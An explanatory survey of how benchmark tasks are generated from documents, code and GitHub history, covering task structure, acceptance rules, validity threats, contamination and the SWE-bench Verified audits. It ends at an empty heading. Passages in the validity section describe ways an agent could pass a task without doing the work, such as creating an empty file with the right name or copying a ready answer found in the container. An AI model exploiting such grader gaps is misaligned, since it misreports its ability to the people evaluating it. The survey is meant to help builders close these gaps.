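# Turning source material into benchmark tasks: pipelines, specifications and threats to validity

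## From source material to a task that can be run and graded

An AI benchmark is a collection of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare models and track progress over time. The tasks can be exam questions, software bugs, or office jobs such as correcting a spreadsheet. People have traditionally written them by hand or borrowed them from tests meant for humans, but many now come from a pipeline, a program usually built around a large language model. The pipeline turns source material (documents, code changes, research papers, descriptions of skills, or a written request) into task instances, which are finished tasks that a model can attempt and a program can grade. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 43.3% used new items written by hand and 31.2% used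 data generated by language models. The two groups overlap because most benchmarks drew on more than one source.

### Why builders automate

Good tasks are expensive. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, Barber and Denain reported on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that sell tasks to them. Most prices fell between $200 and $2,000 per task; $20,000 was possible but rare. The labs buy these tasks mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and a grader scores its attempts, but the same tasks can serve as a benchmark. At those prices, 500 tasks would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. The people interviewed worried less about the money than about maintaining quality as the number of tasks grows. That concern applies to automation too, because a pipeline makes tasks cheaper to write but they still have to be checked.

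Much of the work of creating a task lies outside its wording. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) extended a set of 46 individually designed tasks for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line. They note that each new individually designed task needs a plausible project, a reproducible solution, robust hidden tests and a grader that can award partial credit. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) write that software-engineering researchers keep using old benchmarks for years because creating a new one is so much work.

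In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest score yet reached and too close together to distinguish from noise. They compared the gap between the first and fifth highest scores with its standard error on each of 60 benchmarks, and found high or very high saturation in 29. The share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

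The same study offers mixed evidence on automation. Larger test sets were less saturated, and a pipeline makes large sets easy to produce. But part of that association is arithmetic, because the standard error depends on the number of items. Benchmarks curated by experts held up better than others of similar age, and the fully synthetic ones were too new to judge.

Benchmarks also become less useful once their tasks are public, because copies can end up in the training data for later models, which may then recall answers instead of working them out. A pipeline can be rerun on newer material to produce new tasks without paying a team of experts full price for another set.

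### The parts of a task

A task for an agent has more parts than a quiz item, which needs little more than a question and an expected answer. Several recent benchmarks organize these parts using the folder layout described in *Overview*, the documentation for Harbor, a framework for running agents.

| Part | What it is | Place in the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The text that tells the model what to do | `instruction.md` |
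| Environment | The files, software and services in which the agent works | `environment/` |
| Reference solution | A known answer or program that should pass the task | `solution/` |
| Verifier | The program, test suite or judge model that decides whether an attempt passes | `tests/` |
| Metadata | Settings for the run | `task.toml` |

The environment is usually a container, a sealed package of files and software that starts in the same state on any machine. The agent reads the instruction and works inside the container. The verifier then examines what the agent left there and writes a number, the reward, to a file. A question with a short answer has simpler versions of the same parts. The environment may be a passage to read or nothing, the reference solution is the answer, and the verifier compares two strings or uses another model to judge the answer.

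### One manual page, stage by stage

Suppose a pipeline turns software manuals into command-line tasks, and one of its sources is the manual page for logrotate, a Linux utility that keeps log files from filling the disk. Logrotate rotates a log by renaming the current file, letting a new one begin, and deleting the oldest copies. The example is invented, but the pipeline's stages are typical.

The pipeline first collects the page along with thousands of others, then filters out whatever cannot become a task: duplicates, programs that need a paid account, and pages that describe nothing a test could check. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) screened 600 user requests, workflow descriptions and templates for *DOCOPS*, a benchmark of office-document editing. They dropped 118 for reasons such as needing an outside service or having no verifiable condition of success. They used the remaining 482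 as a pool of ideas for 210 finished tasks.

Next, in the extraction step, a language model reads the manual page and fills in an intermediate representation, a structured record between the source and the finished task.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Manual page of logrotate: the entries on number of copies, compression and delayed compression |
| Skill | Configuring log rotation from a description of the desired result |
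| Goal | Keep four old copies of the application's log, the newest as plain text and the other three compressed |
| Data | `/var/log/app/app.log`, 5,000 lines, with no rotation rules in place |
| Constraints | The rules go in `/etc/logrotate.d/app-retention`; old copies carry numbers, with 1 for the newest |
| Expected outcome | After six rotations, copies 1 to 4 exist, only copy 1 is uncompressed, and each holds the right lines |
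| Metric | Pass or fail; every check must hold |

From this record the pipeline builds a container with logrotate and the sample log inside. It writes an instruction that states the goal and the constraints in a user's words. The reference solution is a short script that creates the rules file. Six times, the verifier adds a numbered line to the log and forces a rotation. It then opens the old copies. Line six should be in copy 1, line five in copy 2, line four in copy 3 and line three in copy 4, and lines one and two should be gone. The verifier doesn't check how the agent wrote the rules, so any configuration that produces the right copies will pass. The candidate then goes through acceptance checks, the automatic tests a draft must pass to enter the benchmark. If it passes, the pipeline packages the files in the layout above.

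The container, the instruction, the solution and the verifier all depend on the same choices, such as how many copies, which path and what counts as finished. A model that writes each part straight from the manual page, without a record, may make these choices differently each time. Bouzenia and Pradel describe the same problem at the search stage. If a request asks for bugs from "popular" projects, one agent may accept a repository with 100 GitHub stars while another requires 1,000. To prevent this, they fix the threshold in writing before any agent starts. Jiang and colleagues call their record a "task-level contract". It holds the input and output paths, the user's request, the permitted scope of the edit and the expected type of output.

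A record also makes a benchmark easier to maintain. *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents* (Saxena, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that move Microsoft's internal services to a new platform, where the requirements keep changing. It separates what to test from how to test it. Developers describe each sub-task in a short document with a goal, context and expected outcome, and the pipeline looks for matching code changes in services that have already moved. When a requirement changes, a developer edits the document and runs the pipeline again.

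Their trial also shows that extraction can miss relevant material. On four code repositories, everything the pipeline selected matched benchmarks that developers had built by hand (a precision of 1), but it found only 25% to 67% of what those benchmarks contained (its recall). Saxena and colleagues found obsolete files in the first version of the handmade benchmarks, which explains some of the low recall. Still, a later stage that works only from the extracted record cannot restore what extraction left out.

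### The acceptance rule and what it misses

Call the instruction *I*, the environment *E*, the reference solution *S* and the verifier *V*. Starting the environment gives an initial state *e*₀, and running the reference solution from there gives a final state *e*ₛ. *V*(*e*) is true when the verifier passes state *e*. A common acceptance rule, which Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, state in equivalent form for command-line tasks, is then

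$$
\text{accept}(I,E,S,V) \;=\; \text{builds}(E)\;\wedge\;\neg V(e_0)\;\wedge\;\text{runs}(S,e_0)\;\wedge\;V(e_S)
$$

The environment must build, the verifier must fail on the untouched environment, the reference solution must run without error, and the verifier must pass after it has run. The log task meets all four conditions. Before anyone writes a rules file, logrotate has nothing to apply, so no old copies appear and the verifier fails. After the reference script has run, the four copies are correct and the verifier passes.

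The instruction appears only on the left side of that formula, so the rule would still accept the task if a builder replaced the request about logs with a request for a poem. The rule also tests the verifier on only two states, but an agent may leave the container in any of a huge number of states.

Suppose the pipeline drops the sentence that names `/etc/logrotate.d/app-retention` from the instruction, but the verifier still loads the rules from that path. The reference solution still writes to the path, because the model that wrote it had access to the record. All four conditions hold. But an agent that puts correct rules in a file called `app-logs` fails, and knowledge of logrotate would not have revealed the right name. Such a task is underspecified, meaning that its verifier requires something the instruction neither states nor lets a solver infer.

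The rule also accepts the task if the sentence is restored but the verifier only checks whether a file with the right name exists, because the file is absent at the start and present after the reference solution. An agent can then pass with a single command that creates an empty file. The same flaw can be subtler. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route but has a checker that tests only the waypoints, so a driving route could earn credit.

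To catch such tasks, builders have to compare the instruction with the verifier. Li and colleagues require a reference solution that earns full marks on every hidden case, and starter files that leave real work to do. They also have a language model check whether the instruction gives enough information to satisfy the grader without revealing hidden answers. According to *Meta-Task* (2026), the review rubric for Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, has 19 criteria, including agreement between tests and instruction, adequate specification and resistance to cheating.

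*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual relative of that benchmark, gives some sense of how much the execution checks miss. Human reviewers rejected about 25% of the tasks they reviewed, all of which had already passed automatic checks that included running the reference solution. Some of the rejected tasks may not have been faulty, since the last reviewer also looks for overlap with existing tasks.

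Builders can also test the verifier on more than two states. *OSWorld 2.0* runs several strong agents on each task and checks their attempts for solutions that the task's author had not foreseen. Jiang and colleagues took 36 correct documents and damaged each in five ways; their verifiers caught 174 of the 180 damaged files. In a separate audit, a human judge agreed with 122 of 128 verifier decisions. The other six were three wrong passes and three wrong fails. In one wrong pass, the agent had put the slides in the requested order but had also changed the dimensions of the whole presentation, which the verifier did not check. In one wrong fail, the agent had correctly removed a blank page, but the check depended on one way of storing a page break.

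### Validity, and three ways to lose it

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task validity from outcome validity, which helps to sort these faults. A task has task validity if a solver can complete it if and only if the solver has the skill under test. It has outcome validity if the verifier passes an attempt if and only if the attempt completed the task. The check that looks only for a file name breaks outcome validity because it passes attempts that haven't done the work. The unstated file name also breaks outcome validity, because it causes the verifier to fail finished work. One could also count the hidden name as part of the task, in which case the fault is in task validity, because the skill alone is no longer enough to complete the task.

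Task validity can fail even when the verifier is faultless. For example, the container's documentation folder might include a finished rules file for exactly this log. If the agent copies that file into place, the logs rotate as requested and the verifier correctly passes the attempt, but the score doesn't measure whether the agent can configure log rotation.

Problems in generated benchmarks often begin when the parts of a task contradict each other. An early draft for DocOps told the agent to modify slide 2 of a PowerPoint file that had only one slide. The pipeline had written a structured specification before it made the file, so having a specification does not guarantee that the parts agree. A human reviewer compared the instruction with the file, rejected the draft and had it corrected before it entered the benchmark. An acceptance rule with a reference solution might have caught this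 error, because a script that opens slide 2 would fail. But the task might equally have passed, because a model that looked at the file first could have edited the only slide and written a verifier to match, so that only the instruction was inconsistent with the rest of the task.

Triviality is the risk that an agent can pass a task without using the intended skill, for example by doing nothing or by guessing. The acceptance rule excludes tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because it requires the verifier to fail on the initial state. It does not exclude tasks that an agent can pass with a lucky guess, an empty file with the right name, or a ready-made answer in a documentation folder.

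Contamination is a model's exposure, during training, to a task, its answer or the source behind it. These exposures have different remedies. For the log task, exposure to the source is almost certain, because the manual page has been on the web for many years. Whether that matters depends on the claim being tested. A model that can administer a Linux server is expected to know the manual, but the page is unsuitable for testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar tool from documentation. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) similarly holds that prior access matters when it lets a model reach the score without the claimed capability. Its example is a private clinical genomics benchmark with questions written from published case reports. Keeping the benchmark private does not help, because models may have been trained on the reports before it existed.

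Exposure to the instance means that the model has seen the instruction or question, while exposure to the answer means that it has also seen the solution. Holding the benchmark back prevents both, as long as nobody leaks it. In *DCR*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the difference by continuing to train small models on contaminated text. One model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 29.2% on a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative. After training on the benchmark's items, it scored 94.6% without labels and 94.9% with them. The starting score is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model probably failed at first to answer in the expected form, and part of the gain may come from learning the format. On school arithmetic, the same model rose from 4.9% to 13.7% after training without answers and to 12.1% with them. These are small models and simple tests, but the results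 suggest that publishing the questions and keeping only the answers secret gives a benchmark little protection.

Angulo and colleagues also count answers that an agent finds during the run, for example in the version history of a code repository inside the container, or on the open web. New tasks from new sources do not prevent this, so the builder has to isolate the environment and read the run transcripts. In the log task, the obvious leak would be a container image that still included the `solution/` folder.

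## Question sets written from documents: YourBench

The simplest task a pipeline can write is a question with a known answer. No code has to run, so the pipeline needs no container. YourBench, an open-source tool from the AI company Hugging Face, writes such questions from any documents a user supplies. A hospital could load its treatment guidelines and get a test of how well a model handles them, without asking doctors to write the questions. Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues (2025), in *Yourbench*, put the cost at under $15 per model.

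### From document to question

In Hugging Face's *YourBench*, the user lists the stages in a configuration file and the program runs them in order. The first stage converts PDFs, Word files and web pages into Markdown, a plain-text format with marks for headings and tables. Conversion errors are hard to catch later. If the columns of a dosage table become misaligned, for example, every later check will compare the questions with the damaged table.

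A language model then summarizes the whole document, and the program splits the text into chunks. The model that writes the questions gets a chunk along with the summary for context. YourBench can also combine several chunks to generate a multi-hop question, whose answer depends on facts from more than one place.

Several models generate questions from the same material, because each tends to produce different topics and phrasing. They return each question in a record with its answer and the passages that support it, and users can define further fields, such as a difficulty rating. This record is almost the finished task, whereas a similar record for the log-rotation task in the previous section still had to be turned into a container, a script and a test. From the same manual page, a model might generate the question "Which old copy of a log stays uncompressed when delayed compression is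 on?", with the answer "the newest" and a citation to the sentence about postponing compression until the next rotation.

The program then searches the source for each cited passage and scores how closely the wording matches. Questions that cite invented quotations get low scores, and the program discards them. Finally, it removes near-duplicates, which are common when several models write questions from the same page. To find them, it converts each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups questions with similar vectors.

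Neither filter involves answering the question. If the model had answered "the oldest" to the question about delayed compression, the cited sentence would still be in the manual, and the question would pass both filters with a wrong answer key.

### How many questions are sound

Shashidhar and colleagues had people review a sample of generated questions. The reviewers judged about 85% of them valid, meaning roughly that the question was clear and a reader could answer it from the source. The source documents came from Tempora-0325, a collection of more than 7,000 texts that all appeared after a cut-off in March 2025. When a model writes or answers questions about a famous text, it may use what it learned about that text in training instead of the document itself, which cannot happen with a text that appeared after its training.

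Other builders have found fewer faults. Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, generated questions from six free textbooks and checked 120 of them by hand. In 111 cases the question was well formed and the answer correct, but the textbook passage fully supported only 104. Sometimes the model had added a true fact that was not in the passage. In other cases the question referred to a text that the test-taker would not see. One question asked about the protective films on the Statue of Liberty and on stainless steel "based on the descriptions provided". Its answer key said the film on the steel was chromium oxide. That is correct, but the reviewers marked the key wrong because the textbook mentions only "an oxide layer".

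In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) present BenchMaker, which writes questions from a short description of the ability to be tested rather than from documents. They reviewed 80 questions and found three with wrong answers and three that were confusing, a combined error rate of 7.5%, the same as in the textbook trial. With a sample of 80, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3.5% and 15%, so the result is not clearly better than YourBench's.

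*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), which describes a benchmark generator covering text, images and audio, reports the highest figures. Two reviewers each labeled 50 questions from each of 16 generated benchmarks, and average pass rates were between 98.2% and 99.6%. But the reviewers judged only whether a question matched its evidence and fitted the requested task. Only judge models scored whether the answers were valid. A question with a wrong answer key could therefore pass the human review, so the percentages are not comparable with YourBench's 85%.

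### Agreement with human-written benchmarks

Checking questions by hand is slow, so builders also test the same models on the generated questions and on a respected human-written benchmark, then compare the results statistically. They argue that if the results agree, the generated questions must measure much the same thing as the benchmark. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the models, while Pearson's compares their scores and equals 1 when the models' paired scores lie on a rising straight line.

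The first version of the YourBench paper recreated seven subjects of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, from short source texts. The models scored lower than on the original questions but ranked in the same order, a Spearman correlation of 1. For the published version, Shashidhar and colleagues recreated MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, and tested 86 models with 400 million to 405 billion parameters. Pearson correlations with scores on the original benchmark ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. *AutoTaskEval* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers the same kind of evidence for a generator that works from legal texts.

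Majurski and Matuszek took existing question sets in which each human-written question comes with a passage, had models write new questions from the same passages, and compared the two versions. For multiple-choice questions from a mix of five writer models, the Spearman correlation was 0.91 and the Pearson correlation 0.74 (an earlier draft gave 0.97 and 0.75). For open-ended questions, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.61, while the Pearson correlation was nearly unchanged at 0.72. They also report rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.97 for questions about two research papers, but those figures compare generated sets with each other, not with human-written questions.

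GPT-4o mini wrote BenchMaker's language-understanding questions for about half a cent each. Across 21 models, scores on these questions had a Pearson correlation of 0.969 with scores on MMLU-Pro. Sample size affects such figures, and with 125 questions instead of 500, the correlation was 0.898.

| Study | Source of the questions | Human-written benchmark | Agreement | Faults found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
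| Shashidhar and colleagues | Documents | MMLU-Pro | Pearson 0.91–0.99 | About 15%, in questions on Tempora-0325 |
| Majurski and Matuszek | Passages from existing question sets | The original questions | Spearman 0.91, Pearson 0.74 (multiple choice) | Not counted |
| Majurski and Matuszek | Six textbooks | Six subjects of MMLU-Pro | Spearman 0.83, Pearson 0.78 | 9 of 120 incorrect, 16 of 120 not fully supported |
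| Yuan and colleagues | A written request | MMLU-Pro | Pearson 0.969 | 6 of 80 |

BenchMaker's writer model was given no documents, yet its questions agreed more closely with MMLU-Pro than the textbook questions did. High agreement therefore can't show that questions written from documents are faithful to their source.

### What a matching order can hide

Agreement is also weak evidence that the questions are valid. Let *θ* be a model's accuracy on valid questions, *K* the share of invalid ones, and *p* the chance that the model's answer to an invalid question happens to match the key. The score it receives is then

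$$
\pi = (1-K)\,\theta + K\,p
$$

Yuan and colleagues use this formula to estimate how much wrong labels distort a comparison. If 15% of a set of four-choice questions are invalid, as in the YourBench review, and models answer those at chance, so *p* is 0.25, then a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 25% = 80.25%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 54.75%. The models are still ranked correctly, but both scores are too low and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 25.5.

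The two models would stay in the right order even if far more of the questions were invalid. With 90% invalid, they would score 31.5% and 28.5%, which is still the right order given enough questions. Pearson's correlation would not reveal the problem either. As long as *K* and *p* are the same for every model, the observed score is a linear function of the true score, so the correlation between them is exactly 1 apart from sampling noise.

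Yuan and colleagues' own experiments show that the two qualities are only loosely connected. For mathematics questions, they added their techniques one at a time and took two measurements at each step. They measured the correlation with MATH, a human-written benchmark, and had a judge model score the correctness of the labels on a scale where MATH gets 1. A self-correction step raised label correctness from 0.660 to 0.928, but the correlation only from 0.780 to 0.792. A second correction step raised them to 0.987 and 0.851. Adding two techniques that make questions harder then lowered label correctness to 0.922 but raised the correlation to 0.931, probably because harder questions spread the models' scores further apart.

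Majurski and Matuszek also found that model-written questions can rank models much as human-written ones do, even when the scores themselves correlate poorly. Models tend to write long questions because the prompt tells them to include everything needed to avoid ambiguity, and the extra detail can make the answer easier to find. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Scores on its questions had a Pearson correlation of only 0.28 with scores on the human-written questions, but the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.75.

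Wrong labels of this kind make real differences between models harder to detect, although they don't create false ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude from the formula that a certain proportion of wrong labels "will not affect the statistical significance of model ranking", but by the significance test in the same paper, they increase the number of questions needed. If two models have true accuracies of 82% and 80%, about 2,080 valid questions are enough for the difference to reach the 5% level. If 15% of the questions are invalid and models answer them at chance, it takes about 3,720. BenchMaker writes 500 questions per request by default.

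The order itself is safe only if all models are equally lucky on the invalid questions. If model A is better than model B on the valid questions, B still comes out ahead when

$$
K\,(p_B-p_A) \;>\; (1-K)\,(\theta_A-\theta_B)
$$

If 15% of the questions are invalid, the models' results on them cannot reverse the 30-point gap in the first example. They can reverse the order of the models at 82% and 80% if B's rate of matching the key on invalid questions is only about 11 points higher than A's.

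Unequal luck of that kind is plausible because a model also wrote the answer key. If B is that model, or a close relative, it may make the same mistakes as the key and get credit for them. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), models wrote texts for translation and then graded the translations. Each resulting benchmark favored the model that made it, strongly enough that the model ranked itself first. Part of this bias came from the grading, which a multiple-choice test with a fixed key avoids, but part came from the texts alone. More varied texts reduced the bias without removing it. *Silencer* (2025) also traces the bias of question-writing models to several causes. Using several writer models, as YourBench does, should reduce the advantage of any one model, but it won't help if they all make the same mistake.

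Badly written questions can also affect models unequally. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against a 19-rule rubric from education research. When they removed the questions with writing errors, the ranking of models changed by more than chance would explain. They also found faults in MMLU-Pro, where model-written wrong options left some questions with implausible choices and others with more than one correct answer. Three of the four comparisons in the table use MMLU-Pro as the reference, so some of the agreement could come from shared faults.

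The choice of models also affects the correlation. The largest of the 86 models in the YourBench comparison has about a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly. People choosing a model usually compare a few strong ones with similar scores, and a high correlation across all 86 is weak evidence that the questions can tell such models apart.

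Agreement is still useful evidence, because a set of pure noise would not reach a correlation of 0.9, and a low correlation is a useful warning. When Majurski and Matuszek used a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters to write multiple-choice questions, the Spearman correlation was only 0.25. But someone may build a test from a hospital's guidelines because MMLU does not cover them, and in that case a different ranking of models could be correct.

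Checking the answers matters even more when a benchmark is meant to be difficult. AutoBencher, an earlier system by Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues, made difficulty an explicit goal. The user specifies what the benchmark should be like, and a model searches for topics on which existing models do badly. It writes the questions using reference material that the tested models don't see, which helps keep the answers correct. Without this material, the search would select broken questions as readily as hard ones, since models fail both.

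Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect in *BenchBench*. They had models write 16,669 questions from structured summaries of existing benchmarks and kept 14,893 after removing those that were ambiguous, had wrong answer keys or were otherwise faulty. They removed 3.5% to 14.1% of the questions from each of the six main writer models. The models with more faulty questions also tended to write remaining questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones, with a correlation of about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that many sets look hard because they are invalid. But the evidence is thin, because the correlation rests on six averages and shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures.

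### Asking without the source, then with it

A more direct test is to have a model attempt each task twice, first without the source and then with it. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such a check for SkillGenBench, a set of 187 tasks built from code repositories and long documents. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn this material into a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can reuse. A task that a model can do without the material does not test that ability.

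A strong model such as GPT-5 first attempts each task from memory alone, and the pipeline sends the task back for revision if the model passes at least 20% of the time. The model then tries again with the full source. The pipeline sends the task back if the pass rate reaches 50%, because a task that a model can solve just by reading the source is too easy for this purpose. An impossible task would get through both checks with a pass rate of zero, so Zhou and colleagues add a third step, in which a model writes a reference skill and improves it using feedback from the tests. If attempts with that skill still fail, the task goes back too. People review the remaining tasks.

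Question sets need different thresholds. A model that guesses on four-choice questions is right 25% of the time, so a 20% limit would reject nearly everything. Builders can compare the result with chance over repeated attempts, or remove the options and ask for a written answer. In a reading test, the run with the source instead serves to check the questions. A strong model should usually answer correctly when given the page, so a failure suggests a problem with the question.

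| Without the source | With the source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The answer depends on the document |
| Passes | Passes | The model knew or guessed the answer |
| Fails | Fails | The question is very hard, or faulty |
| Passes | Fails | The key may not match the document |

The question about stainless steel might belong in the last row. A model without the textbook would probably answer "chromium oxide", which matches the answer key, while a model that followed the textbook closely might say only "an oxide layer". The first row corresponds to the acceptance rule for executable tasks.

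A model can answer correctly without the source for several reasons. For example, the options may give the answer away, which makes the question trivial. Balepur and colleagues test for this by showing three models only the options and asking them to pick an answer, then guess the question. They count a correct choice as evidence of a shortcut only if the models guess a different question, because a model that reconstructs the real question has in effect answered it as intended.

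A model may also pass because it has general knowledge of the subject or because it saw the document in training. The run without the source cannot distinguish between these causes, but this hardly matters for a test of reading, since either one lets the model answer without reading the document.

New wording does not rule out any of this. Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) argue that benchmarks generated at the time of testing eliminate "instance-level contamination by construction". That is true of the question, which no model can have seen before it was written. But if the question is about an old document, such as the logrotate manual or a free online textbook, a model may have seen the answer in training. Balepur and colleagues' contamination check would not flag such a question, because it searches for the question online and is designed to ignore pages that contain only the knowledge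 behind it.

Tempora-0325 deals with this by using new documents, much as some coding benchmarks collect tasks by date. This works only for models whose training data ends before the documents appeared. New documents also repeat old facts. For example, a company's press release from April 2025 may give the year the company was founded, and a model that never saw the press release could easily answer a question about that year. Builders therefore need to test each new model without the source, even when the documents are recent.

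## Bug-fixing tasks taken from code history: SWE-bench and its audits

In a question set written from documents, a model writes the answer key, which can be wrong. SWE-bench instead builds tasks for coding agents from software projects, where people have already tried out the answers. On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, a user reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A developer then proposes a code change, called a pull request, often with new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it once they are satisfied. Each resolved issue therefore provides a problem, a solution and often tests to check the solution.

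### From a merged fix to a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and discarded candidates that would not install or whose test results did not improve. That left 2,294 tasks, about one in 40 of the original pull requests.

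Every part of a task comes directly from the project's history. The instruction is the text of the issue, and the environment is the code before the fix. The developer's change to the program, without the tests, is the reference solution, or gold patch. The verifier runs the project's tests, including the pull request's tests, which the agent never sees. No model writes any of this, and there is no intermediate representation to keep the parts consistent.

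Write *c*₀ for the code before the fix, *c*₁ for the code after it, and *T* for the tests as the pull request left them. The verifier uses two sets of tests:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{fail-to-pass} &= \{\,t \in T : t \text{ fails on } c_0 \text{ and passes on } c_1\,\}\\
\text{pass-to-pass} &= \{\,t \in T : t \text{ passes on both } c_0 \text{ and } c_1\,\}
\end{aligned}
$$

A fail-to-pass test checks whether the agent fixed the problem, and a pass-to-pass test checks whether it broke something that used to work. The agent resolves the task only if its code passes every test of both kinds. A candidate needs at least one fail-to-pass test to enter the benchmark. This is effectively the acceptance rule from the first section, and like that rule, it doesn't check the instruction. It also admits tasks with little testing of the fix. About 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, although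 the average is 9.1 and one task has 1,633.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which the test matches the issue report. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function `kernS` turns text into a formula. A user reported that `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on the same text and compares the result with the correct formula, so any working fix will pass.

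In another example from the same source, the test doesn't match the issue. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they had missed something. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test checks for a deprecation warning with the exact wording they agreed on in the pull request discussion. An agent sees only the user's question, so if it makes the `copy` setting work, which is a reasonable response, it fails the test.

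### Three reviewers for each task

Claude 2, the best model in the original study, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By August 2024 the best agents had reached 20%, and OpenAI suspected that faulty tasks were holding scores down. Working with SWE-bench's creators, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or flagged another major problem.

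This strict rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged the issue text in 38.3% and the tests in 61.1%, so at least 31% had both problems. About 540 tasks remained. OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. It published this set as SWE-bench Verified, along with the reviewers' ratings.

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, compared with 16% on the full set. Scores also rose within individual difficulty bands, so Verified's larger share of easy tasks does not fully explain the increase. The filter had evidently removed tasks that no agent could fairly be expected to solve.

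AI companies soon adopted Verified as a standard measure in their launch announcements. In June 2025 Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks were still flawed, partly because maintainers had vetted and merged every fix. But a maintainer who merges a fix has judged that the code is good, not that a stranger could write equivalent code from the issue alone.

### The tests that Verified kept

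OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a higher number of flawed tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified the faults they reported.

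They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 (35.5% of the 138), the tests required a detail of the developer's implementation that a correct fix did not need. In 26 (18.8%), the tests checked features that the issue did not mention. The other seven (5.1%) had assorted problems.

The task pylint-4551 has an over-strict test. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes Pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a piece of software. A user complained that Pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter `a` hinted as text, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name, but the name does not appear in the user's issue. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and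 none of the tests in the file run, so the agent fails the task without having its diagrams checked.

The import also fails on the old code, because the function did not exist yet. A filter that checks only whether a test goes from failing to passing can mistake this error for evidence that the test detects the bug. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a later pipeline for building tasks from GitHub issues, calls this pattern "error2pass". Its case study found that such tasks can understate models' abilities and concluded that the tasks are unsuitable for benchmarks.

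In sympy-18199, the tests cover features that the instruction leaves out. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` searches for whole numbers *x* that satisfy

$$
x^n \equiv a \pmod p
$$

which means that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *p* divides *a* exactly, *x* = 0 is a solution, and a user reported that the function missed it. The user's example had *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17. An agent can fix this with a few lines that handle the case. But the developer's pull request resolved three issues at once, and it also extended the function to composite moduli, values of *p* that are not prime. The task's instruction contains only the issue about the missing zero, while its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the described repair correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

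### How many of the 500 are flawed

The figure of 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. OpenAI chose them because a strong model kept failing them, and faulty tests are one reason why models fail, so they should contain a larger share of faulty tasks than the benchmark as a whole. They make up 27.6% of the 500. If *q* is the unknown share of faulty tasks among the other 362, the rate for all of Verified is

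$$
0.276 \times 0.594 + 0.724\,q \;\approx\; 0.164 + 0.724\,q
$$

If *q* is zero, the rate is 16.4% (82 known cases out of 500), and if *q* is 5%, the rate is 20%. Since o3 solved the other tasks consistently, few of them can have tests that are impossible to pass. But some may have tests that are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Weak tests make tasks easier to pass, so the selection would tend to miss them. The 16.4% is therefore best treated as a minimum, and it is well above Epoch's estimate.

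The 82 tasks also help explain why progress had slowed. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the record at the time. Models do pass some of them, which OpenAI attributes to the models remembering the missing information.

### What the models remembered

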